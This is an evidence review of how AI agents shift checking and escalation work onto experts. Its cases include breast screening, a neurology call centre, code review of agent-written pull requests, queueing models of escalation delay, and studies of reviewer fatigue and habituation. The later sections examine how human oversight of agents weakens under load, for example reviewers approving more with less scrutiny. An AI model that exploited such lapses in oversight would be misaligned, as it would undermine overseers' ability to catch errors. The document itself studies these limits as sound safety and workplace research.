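Data from breast screening show how long highly paid experts spend on routine and other cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations and 67 seconds on each of the rest. If radiologists stopped reading the examinations tagged as normal, they would read about 57% fewer examinations but save only about 43% of their reading time.

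This is the selection effect in Canale's labour account, here with real cases and experts. However, the radiologists could see the tags, so they may have read some examinations faster because the software had tagged them normal, not because they were easier. The software also sometimes prompted radiologists to reconsider an examination they had judged unsuspicious. These examinations took a median of 99 seconds, compared with 16 for those tagged normal. The extra time may be worthwhile if it leads to finding a cancer, but it is new work for an expert.

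Saving a lot of time on one task can still leave an expert's total workload only slightly lower. In Norway, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Replacing one of them with AI would halve the hours spent on screen-reading but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Each examination takes 30 to 60 seconds to read, and radiologists at the breast centres also have other duties. Similarly, a few extra exceptions a day would add little to a doctor's workload unless they took a long time or kept interrupting other work.

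A neurology practice in Florida offers an example closer to a secretary's job. In March 2026, an AI system began answering all of the practice's 400–500 daily calls. The system collects the caller's details and the reason for the call, answers routine questions and passes other calls to the front desk, the billing department or the clinical team. The calls it passes on include those that need clinical judgement, urgent triage or a provider's review of a prescription. Because the system was not connected to the practice's health records, staff still booked the appointments, wrote up the records and processed the prescriptions.

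*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) reports that the backlog of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to fewer than ten. It estimates that the practice saves about $216,500 a year in labour, roughly the cost of three American office workers. The savings estimate comes from a financial model, and the authors are assessing their own practice. The paper also counts 5,484 "communication encounters" in 86 days, or 64 a day, which is hard to reconcile with 400–500 calls a day even if many people called more than once.

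If the backlog shrank that much, patients gained a great deal, and some of the old calls were probably repeat attempts to get through that are no longer needed. The study measured messages and backlogs, not clinicians' time, so it doesn't show whether the neurologists' workload rose or fell. A refill request that used to get lost in the queue now reaches somebody who has to deal with it. This would be better service but also more work for the clinical team, and the practice could easily mistake that extra work for work moved from the front desk.

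Nursing research has the same gap. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, searched five databases up to September 2026 and found 28 relevant reports. Thirteen described systems that met the review's criteria for agent-like behaviour, and only two of these evaluated nurses working with such a system in live care. The evidence did not establish that agents reduce nurses' workload over the whole episode, including checking, correction and escalation. There is reasonable evidence that the cases left for experts take longer than average, but no good measurement yet of how many expert hours an agent adds when it replaces an intermediary.

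### When AI does the coordinating

Intermediaries also give colleagues someone to ask, bargain with and learn from. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in health care, finance and management about the AI systems they use. Most of these systems were less capable than current AI agents, and some did little more than schedule shifts or approve loans. But they had taken over decisions that people used to make or negotiate.

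In the five management interviews, the system's output had become the default for who did what. A crew member at a restaurant or shop chain missed the contact with managers and colleagues "because there is so much less interaction." Workers had used those conversations to ask questions, arrange exceptions and learn the job. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with the system's recommendation had to explain why to the team, while those who followed it didn't have to justify themselves. This makes small adjustments harder. A worker who might once have asked a manager to swap a shift now has to challenge a system, or quietly ignore it, as some did. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work.

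Bank staff, by contrast, had to explain to customers why software had approved or refused their loans, without knowing the reasons themselves. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical insurance problems or natural disasters, which they thought the software had failed to take into account. They had few ways to add such facts or change the result. A dashboard would show these refusals as cases the software had completed, but the employee facing the customer still had to deal with them and lacked the authority to resolve them.

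Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for decisions they no longer control. The doctors they interviewed did not have this problem, because the AI only advised them and they made the final decision. Interviews with 16 people are enough to identify such problems but not to estimate how often they occur. The study also has no comparison with the same workplaces before they adopted AI, so the accounts of lost contact depend on workers' memories.

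A simulation by Ledingham and colleagues gives some idea of how an employer might reorganise work on an AI model's advice. They used a model to redesign 10,000 civil service jobs based on their adverts, without changing any real jobs. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, and almost all the time saved went to assurance, which includes checking work and rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing AI output. The model filled any spare hours mostly with routine reports and monitoring, which AI could largely do too.

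In a second exercise, the researchers had the model remove one post from each of 80 teams and reorganise the rest, so the 6.4% fall in posts was built into the exercise. The model cut a junior post in 33 teams and a middle-grade post in 47, but never a senior post, although 54 of the teams had senior staff. It also merged overlapping jobs, which reduced the number of distinct roles by 17.7%. Because senior staff then held a slightly larger share of the posts, pay would fall by a smaller percentage than headcount.

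The model's most common reasons for choosing a post were that its holder had little authority to make decisions and that its duties overlapped with those of colleagues. Both are true of many intermediaries. A medical secretary who checks a doctor's codes has no formal authority over them and, on paper, duplicates the doctor's responsibility. Ledingham and colleagues suspect that job adverts tend to leave out routine administration, and they assume that work can pass from one person to another without reducing productivity or requiring coordination. They did not ask managers or postholders to check the results, so people who knew these teams could not point out what the adverts had missed.

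## Does checking AI work fall on the most experienced people?

When an AI model redesigned British civil service jobs on paper, almost all the time saved on administration went into checking. Records from software projects can show who does such checking in practice. A programmer who wants to change shared software submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone else normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The system logs who wrote the change, who commented on it, who accepted it and when. Hospitals and law firms rarely keep such a complete record of who checks whose work.

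Software differs from the earlier cases because no secretary is replaced. AI makes code easier to write, so there is more of it to review. The evidence from software can therefore show who checks AI's work, but not whether experts take over the tasks of a colleague who has left. Employers also create this checking work when they replace a secretary with an agent.

There is good reason to expect the checking of AI work to fall on experienced people. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a reviewer's familiarity with the code among the strongest predictors of how many defects the reviewer finds. In open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, usually only trusted core contributors can accept one. *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that a few experts already did a disproportionate share of the reviewing on the mailing list for Linux's memory-management code,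 and that 53.2% of the changes proposed there got no review.

### An early test with GitHub Copilot

The main evidence that AI shifts work onto senior programmers comes from a study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant that suggested code as a programmer typed. GitHub, which hosts much open-source development, launched a limited preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not Java, C++ and several others. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) treated this difference as a natural experiment. It followed 2,755 open-source projects owned by Microsoft, and 1,699 people who contributed to them, for a year before and a year after the launch.

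The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in activity in the unsupported languages from the change in the supported ones. If Python projects received 10% more pull requests after the launch and Java projects 4% more, the estimated effect of Copilot would be roughly 6%. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed equally without Copilot.

Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more code and received 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicts. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more revisions after submitting them. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra revisions as a sign that the submitted code was worse, though stricter reviewers would also lead to more revisions.

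To see who did the work, the paper divides contributors into quarters by how many commits (saved sets of changes) they had made before the launch, and calls the most active quarter "core contributors". The percentages below are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Activity before the launch | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews | Projects in which they reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
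| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% | +1.3% |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% | +5.4% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code, and that core contributors did 19% less of their own programming because they were reviewing 6.5% more code.

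The rise in reviewing could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1% to +14%. The evidence is firmer that core contributors reviewed in more projects.

The fall in original work is statistically clearer, but it depends on measuring work in commits. Core contributors did not submit fewer pull requests, and a pull request can contain several commits, so they may have done the same work in fewer commits. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that each core contributor submitted nine fewer pull requests a year, which its own regression doesn't support. It also reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% relative to everyone else's, but the coefficient implies a fall of 30%.

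The extra reviewing also seems far too small to explain the lost commits. Before the launch, the average core contributor at Microsoft made 976 commits and did 166 reviews a year. The paper estimates that after the launch, the average contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. At the earlier pace, 164 commits took about two months, and ten reviews are very unlikely to take that long.

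Much of the fall could be regression to the mean. Some people counted as core contributors because they had just had an unusually busy year, and they would have slowed down with or without Copilot. Some of the least active had just had a quiet year and would have picked up again. This would produce the pattern in the commits column, where the change goes steadily from a large rise for the least active to a large fall for core contributors. Comparing core contributors in the supported languages with core contributors in the others would remove the problem, but the paper's equations compare them with all contributors in the other languages.

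Regression to the mean doesn't explain the extra reviews, because people who were slowing down would probably have reviewed less too. But normal career progression might explain both changes. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) cites research showing that developers often commit less as they move into core roles and take on more coordination and review. The same missing comparison would show whether this shift happened faster where Copilot was available.

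The researchers also could not see which contributors had access to Copilot. During the preview, access went mainly to staff at Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects, so some of the less active contributors credited with large gains may have had no access until the public release in June 2022, a month before the data end.

The study therefore provides reasonable evidence that projects received more code after Copilot, but weak evidence that the burden fell on senior contributors. Its figures are also a poor guide to the present, because the 2021 tool suggested code to a person who was typing, whereas a current agent can write and submit a whole pull request.

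### Who reviews what agents write?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen more pull requests to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent objected to AI that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 60.7%, including 25.9% who called them a major one.

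Reviewers were also more cautious when AI had written the code. Respondents were asked about a pull request that reorganised some code, was described as not changing what the program does and passed its automated tests. If a person had written it, 52.3% would probably have accepted it without asking for more explanation, compared with only 19.7% if AI had. The question about AI always came second, which may have widened the gap. Still, reviewers who want more explanation will usually spend longer on each submission, and they also have more submissions to review.

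However, less experienced reviewers shared this burden. They were about as cautious as those with long experience. Almost a third of respondents had reviewed code for three years or less, so reviewing is evidently not reserved for senior people. Respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through public review comments, and annoyed reviewers may have been more willing to answer. Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of someone's standing in a project.

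Company records confirm that reviewers have more to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the pull requests completed per engineer. The company reached the target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The average reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, even though automated reviewers had begun to cover more of them than people did. This average does not show how the extra reviews were divided between senior and junior engineers.

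An AI reviewer can also leave people with more to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares project maintainers before and after their projects adopted Copilot's automated reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, than maintainers whose projects had not yet adopted it. One reason was that more pull requests arrived, particularly from people in the first month. A quicker first response may have encouraged contributors to submit more, in which case the tool improved the service for contributors but added to the maintainers' work.

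Cynthia and colleagues make the most direct comparison between senior and other developers. They examined 9,427 pull requests that four coding agents wrote on GitHub up to August 2025, in projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Core developers, defined here by how many pull requests they had written and reviewed, took part only slightly more in review discussions than others. They were more careful to wait until automated checks had passed. Developers in the two groups left an average of 74.1% of accepted pull requests unchanged.

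This suggests the checking falls only a little more heavily on core developers. But the researchers looked for review comments only on the 6,819 pull requests that projects accepted. The other 28% may have taken reviewers a lot of time, particularly if they were the low-effort submissions that Rahman and colleagues' respondents complained about. Reading code also leaves no comment, so an expert who studies a change for an hour and approves it seems to have done little.

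*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the person who started an agent is most often the only one who examines its pull request, whereas pull requests written by people routinely involve a second person. The person who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if it counts as a tool.

Who checks the code therefore depends heavily on how it arrives. A maintainer has to judge agent-written code submitted by a stranger who may not understand it, while an engineer inside a company can check their own agent's work before asking a colleague to review it. An employer that lets every department send agent-written forms to the same specialist will give that specialist the maintainer's problem, even if each form took seconds to produce.

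### The tasks in supervising an agent

Reviewing the result is only one part of supervising an agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) divided supervision into seven tasks. They started from an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. They then watched 19 developers direct agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, and afterwards had each developer draw a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers did not rank the tasks by the seniority they require, so the last column is a judgement based on their examples.

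| Task | What the developer does | Need for senior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | High, because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work and stops it if it goes off course | Moderate, because a stuck agent is obvious but a wrong approach may not be |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
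| Review | Compares the finished work with what was wanted | High for design and security, lower for running tests |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Moderate, because finding the fault is usually the hard part |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction personally | Low for small edits, high for difficult design decisions |
| Update assets | Records lessons in instructions, tests or automatic checks | High when choosing the rule, low when reusing it |

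Planning now includes most of the initial instruction, since an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. A good plan covers what the agent must leave alone as well as what it should build. Only someone who knows which other programs depend on a piece of code can specify what to leave alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that people still do most of the planning. In about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

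Reviewing requires similar knowledge, because an agent fills gaps in the plan by guessing. One developer told Park and colleagues that these guesses became visible only during review. The agent may also add features nobody asked for, or write code that passes every test but is repetitive and hard to maintain. A junior developer can run the tests, but is less likely to notice that a plausible new feature conflicts with a decision the team made years ago.

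The researchers then looked for the seven tasks in discussions among developers on Reddit. In the first 30 threads they read, 366 of 1,114 relevant excerpts were about reviewing, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning. Only 40 were about fixing the agent's work by hand. These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The researchers had also picked threads with plenty of material on supervision.

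By this account, much of what developers discuss concerns two tasks that rely heavily on senior knowledge, and senior people can delegate most of the routine work that falls between those tasks. Some developers already have other agents do part of the monitoring and reviewing. But all 19 participants had at least three years' experience, so the study couldn't test whether beginners would do these tasks worse.

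The division of work between developers and agents is also changing. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that experienced developers did not use agents for complex tasks or a product's core business logic. Agents have improved so much since then that developers probably keep fewer tasks for themselves. When developers hand over a task, they write less code and do more planning and reviewing.

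The same tasks arise when an agent sorts hospital referrals. People have to decide which signs of urgency the agent should look for and notice if it files a dangerous clotting value as routine. The Danish secretary who caught such a value had no medical degree, so the best person to supervise the agent may be an experienced secretary, whose post the hospital was hoping to cut.

### Do senior engineers gain or lose?

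Experiments with earlier tools, which needed much more help than current agents do, mostly found that juniors benefited more from AI. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers gained most, while seniors who knew their code well gained little or nothing. In another experiment, AI slowed experienced open-source maintainers down by 19% in their own projects, though they believed it had sped them up.

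More recent evidence is more favorable for senior engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Microsoft introduced coding agents in early 2026. Engineers one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent than mid-level engineers, and the two most junior grades had 13–14% lower odds. One developer called such tools "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers", who can break work into pieces and judge the results. Several senior engineers said that agents let them hand over coding and concentrate on architecture, review and coordination. But the senior engineers who tried the agent were no more likely than mid-level engineers to keep using it, and the number of people who try a tool is weak evidence of how much it helps them.

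The company with the doubling target is a better test of whether reviewing crowds out senior engineers' own work. If reviewing did, seniors should have gained less than juniors as the load on reviewers doubled. He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in gains between levels of seniority, and managers gained the most relative to their previous output. Senior engineers there could evidently produce more even while reviewers had more to do.

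This counts against applying Xu and colleagues' account to current agents. An agent can write code while its user reviews somebody else's, so reviewing no longer takes time away from coding in the same way. However, conditions at the company were unusually favourable, since engineers had no limit on AI spending, and developers chose when to start using it. Pull request counts also don't measure how long seniors worked or how carefully they reviewed. There was little gain in old code, so a senior engineer who mainly maintains an old system may have gained much less.

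Anthropic's figures are an extreme case. The company reported in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions. Its engineers increasingly spend their time directing and reviewing. In the second quarter of 2026 they delivered eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder, which adds that the actual productivity gain is unclear. If people reviewed every line, they would have to read eight times as much code.

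None of these figures shows which engineers do the reviewing. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had submitted 22 AI-written pull requests one day and 27 the day before (Fortune, 2026). If a colleague spent ten minutes on each, reviewing those two days of work would take over eight hours. A senior engineer can therefore gain a great deal from agents and still pass a day's work to someone else. The reviewer might also be senior, or might be another agent.

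*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for the vast majority of changes, and that requiring more is wasteful. People would then concentrate on the design of the whole system. If this is right, experts could do far fewer reviews even as the amount of code grows. But this is a proposal, and saving experts' time would not show that agents catch enough errors to justify it.

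### Expertise and rank

In Anthropic's session data, knowing the subject matters more than being a programmer. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

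Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if an AI model judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions of the same kind of work and similar value, but they may still exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that goes well can make its user look more expert. Anthropic also sells the agent it studied.

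Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. If checking other people's AI work follows the same pattern, somebody with a sound knowledge of the subject can do most of it, and an employer doesn't need its most expensive expert. The data can't establish this, because they measure how well people direct an agent on their own tasks. Catching a rare but dangerous error in somebody else's work could require much deeper expertise.

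Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, argues that experienced engineers get growing benefits from agents while newcomers fall behind. But the evidence Bhati cites is that people with more experience using Claude succeed more often, and those people may be quite junior engineers. A young developer who has used agents every day for a year could easily direct them better than a colleague with twenty years at the company, though the colleague would be more likely to know why the old billing system must not change.

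In other professions, who checks can depend more on formal responsibility than on knowledge. Radiologists in the German breast-screening programme read even the examinations that software had tagged as normal, so highly paid doctors still checked the easy cases. An employer can give easy checks to lower-paid staff only if the rules allow those staff to sign off on them.

Agents can also move technical work to experts in other fields. In Anthropic's data, people outside software had a verified success in 29% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. A lawyer can have an agent write a program that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts, without asking a programmer. But the lawyer has to test the program and may have to repair it when the contracts change. The firm saves a programmer's time and may get a tool it would never have paid for, but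 any count of the labour involved should include the hours the lawyer spends on the tool.

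## Does the extra load weaken oversight?

Experts who take over an intermediary's work while also checking an AI agent could become worse at checking in three ways. They may reach a case too late, look at it less carefully, or lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. The evidence for lost time is mostly arithmetic. The evidence for lost attention comes from simulations and records of how people review software, and the evidence for lost knowledge comes from an old argument and a few contested field studies.

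### Waiting for an expert

Suppose an agent passes six cases an hour to an expert who can clear ten. The expert has time to spare, yet cases still have to wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Queueing theory gives the average wait as

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of escalations that arrive per hour and μ is the number the expert can clear. Here the wait is 6 / (10 × 4) = 0.15 hours, or nine minutes. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they run, uses a general version of this formula that covers any number of experts.

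If displaced work takes up a third of the expert's time, the expert can clear only 6.67 escalations an hour, and the average wait rises to 81 minutes. That is nine times as long as before, because the wait depends mainly on how much time the expert has left over. Six escalations need 36 minutes of work an hour, so the time left for catching up falls from 24 minutes to four.

| Share of the expert's time lost | Minutes left per hour | Share of those minutes that escalations need | Average wait |
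|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% | 9 minutes |
| One sixth | 50 | 72% | 19 minutes |
| One quarter | 45 | 80% | 32 minutes |
| One third | 40 | 90% | 81 minutes |
| Two fifths | 36 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The 81-minute figure assumes that displaced work takes a third of the expert's time even when escalations are waiting. If the expert could drop that work as soon as an escalation arrived, the average wait would stay at nine minutes, because the work would fit into the gaps between escalations. Much of a secretary's work, such as correcting codes, can be interrupted. If the expert had to finish the current task first, the average wait would be about 15 minutes with 15-minute tasks and about 34 minutes with hour-long tasks.

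Sharing a queue also helps. If two experts had each lost a third of their time but took cases from a joint queue of 12 an hour, each case would wait 38 minutes on average. The same lost hours can therefore do a lot of damage or very little, depending on how the organisation arranges the work. But a doctor whose day is already full of patients has few gaps for other work.

Long cases also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make every task wait longer. AI drafts make most tasks short, but an error that slips through comes back as a long repair that delays everything behind it. In the paper's formula, the wait depends on the average of the squared task times, so a 41-minute case counts 1,681 times as much as a one-minute case.

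Suppose the expert with no displaced work used to average six minutes per escalation. Now nine in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 41. The average handling time falls to five minutes, but the average wait rises from nine minutes to 17. A doctor has a queue like this if they can settle most escalations at a glance but occasionally have to reconstruct a patient's whole course of treatment.

In the same model, an agent can rescue an overloaded team under two conditions. Checking and repairing the agent's work must together take less human time than doing the work by hand, as in the labour account, and the agent must take on a large enough share of the work.

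### Answers that come too late

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Besanson argues that every escalation needs a time limit, based on how long people can still undo the action before its consequences build up: "Escalation without a bound is not human oversight". If the answer comes after that point, the expert can only learn what went wrong. By this standard, a hospital can't say that a doctor oversees its agent just because the agent's warnings reach the doctor's inbox.

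When the average wait exceeds the limit, an organisation can add experts, change which cases the agent escalates, or forbid the action outright. As a last resort, Besanson wants the system to refuse any action that nobody has reviewed in time. In one example, an agent that places purchase orders must hold any order of €50,000 or more for a manager, and it cancels the order if no decision comes within ten minutes.

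With six such orders an hour, the queueing model predicts that an expert with no displaced work would fail to reach about 15% of them in time, while an expert who had lost a third of their time to displaced work would miss about 29%. Besanson has not tested the queueing part of the design on real data, so these percentages only show what the model implies.

Refusing by default protects a company from bad purchases, but it also blocks some good ones. In other settings there is no safe default. The Danish secretary who caught the dangerous clotting value was handling a referral for a patient who might have been at home and at risk. An agent that waited for a doctor's answer before acting would have left the patient in the same position as a wrong decision would have.

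A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check less. The expert in the example above has 40 minutes an hour for escalations and already needs 36 of them. One more minute on each case would raise that to 42, and the queue would never clear. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that the best response to such pressure is to let more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unchecked and to spend less time even on the risky ones. Even a conscientious, alert reviewer may therefore check less. This result again comes from a model, but Bartolucci and Vivo apply it to the people who are probably shortest of time, such as senior reviewers and specialists who handle escalations.

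### Reviewers who tire

A tired reviewer may answer promptly and still miss an error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case, and finds that sending the reviewer more of an agent's actions can make the system less safe.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and judged 83 of the actions dangerous enough to block or to need a person's approval. An AI model scores most of the actions for risk, simple rules score the clear cases, and every action above a chosen score goes to the reviewer.

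The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowers its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If few actions go to the reviewer, the agent carries out dangerous ones that nobody has seen, but if nearly all do, the reviewer tires from checking harmless requests and approves dangerous ones.

| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if everything is escalated |
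|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people. Turan acknowledges that it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the rate of decline to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break, unlike any real person. The percentages mean little because real agents propose a much smaller proportion of dangerous actions. The labels for which actions are safe or dangerous are also open to dispute. When Turan had an AI model judge the same actions in three different roles, it considered 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role.

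The model does offer a way to think about displaced work. If a morning of correcting codes used up half of a reviewer's initial capacity of 50 reviews, the share of dangerous actions that go ahead would rise from 22% to 42%, even at the safest escalation rate. That assumes correcting codes tires a person in the same way as judging an agent's actions, which it might not, since a change of task can also be restful.

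### Do reviewers become less careful with experience?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline in real reviewers. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, over about seven months of 2025. They put the group's 11,429 reviews in order of each person's experience and compared earlier reviews with later ones.

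Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes halved.

The 14.5-point figure compares the two ends of the trend. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, but 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

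Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes begin to approve without looking closely. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either, so the rise in approvals wasn't due to smaller changes being easier to approve. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

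All of this could also happen if the agents' code got better. Companies updated all four of the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but had no measure of the code's quality. Better code from agents would get more approvals and need fewer comments, and these changes would appear only in reviews of agents' code. A reviewer who has learned that an agent rarely gets a certain kind of change wrong is right to spend less time on it. The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and the result pointed to experience. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate reliably.

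The study provides even less evidence about whether a heavy load is to blame. Pull requests waited longer for a review as time went on, a median of 13.5 hours in the later period against 3.9 in the earlier one, which suggests that reviewers had more to do. If overload were causing the approvals, reviewers whose waiting times grew should also have become more approving. The relationship between the two was very weak and could easily be chance. There is good evidence that people approve more of agents' code and comment less as they gain experience with it, but hardly any that overwork is the reason.

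### Twice the pull requests per reviewer

At the software company that set out to double its output, the average reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. He et al. also tracked how the company reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
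| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so these percentages hide some large changes in absolute numbers. Roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The number that a person commented on also rose, by around two-thirds, which was only slightly more than the increase in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing to give, and the extra pull requests got an approval without comment, an AI review, or both.

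The queue for careful review behaved much as the queueing model predicts. In a study by He and colleagues, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to completion before the surge. That threshold then rose to about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered only because the company sent a smaller share of its pull requests through careful review.

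The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output from the same study. The researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI raised output, because developers adopted it at different times. They could not do this for reviews, because everyone got the AI reviewers at about the same time. The review figures therefore show a trend at one company where several things were changing. Part of the decline was deliberate, since the company had begun to let AI tools approve some changes by themselves. Reviewers who approved a change without commenting may also have read it carefully.

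The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Reviewers also didn't seem to check AI-written pull requests less carefully. These drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

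Less human checking is harmless if the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, or if people were finding little in the first place. But reversals and quick bug fixes would not reveal a security hole that nobody has discovered, or code that becomes harder to maintain each year. A company could learn more by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch under their real workload. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests such tests, along with limits on how much each reviewer handles.

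### Public projects moved the other way

In open-source software, people have started to review more of what agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyzes 2,860 public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests these projects accepted had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written ones. The median time to accept an agent's pull request also grew, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

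The paper describes this trend as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but one study measured whether anyone reviewed a change, and the other measured how reviewers made their decisions. Projects could easily have reviewed more agent-written changes while giving each one less attention.

A review also counts here if it came only from the developer who had started the agent. Averaged across projects, that developer was the only reviewer of 40.1% of accepted agent-written pull requests, whereas authors were the only reviewers of 21.5% of human-written ones. The drop to 12% is therefore good evidence that people no longer ignore agents' work, but weaker evidence that an independent person checks it.

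The projects also seem to have chosen which changes to review. Those that accepted some changes without review left 69% of the agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. This is roughly what Bartolucci and Vivo would recommend to a busy team, if the team judges the risks correctly.

So adopting agents doesn't by itself determine how much people check. A company under pressure to double its output came to rely less on human review, while thousands of public projects with no such target came to rely more on it. An employer that replaces secretaries to save money is probably more like the company.

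### Knowing what a mistake looks like

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice, and know less about the situation the machine is dealing with, as the machine becomes able to do more. They are therefore least prepared to step in when it fails, which is when they are needed most.

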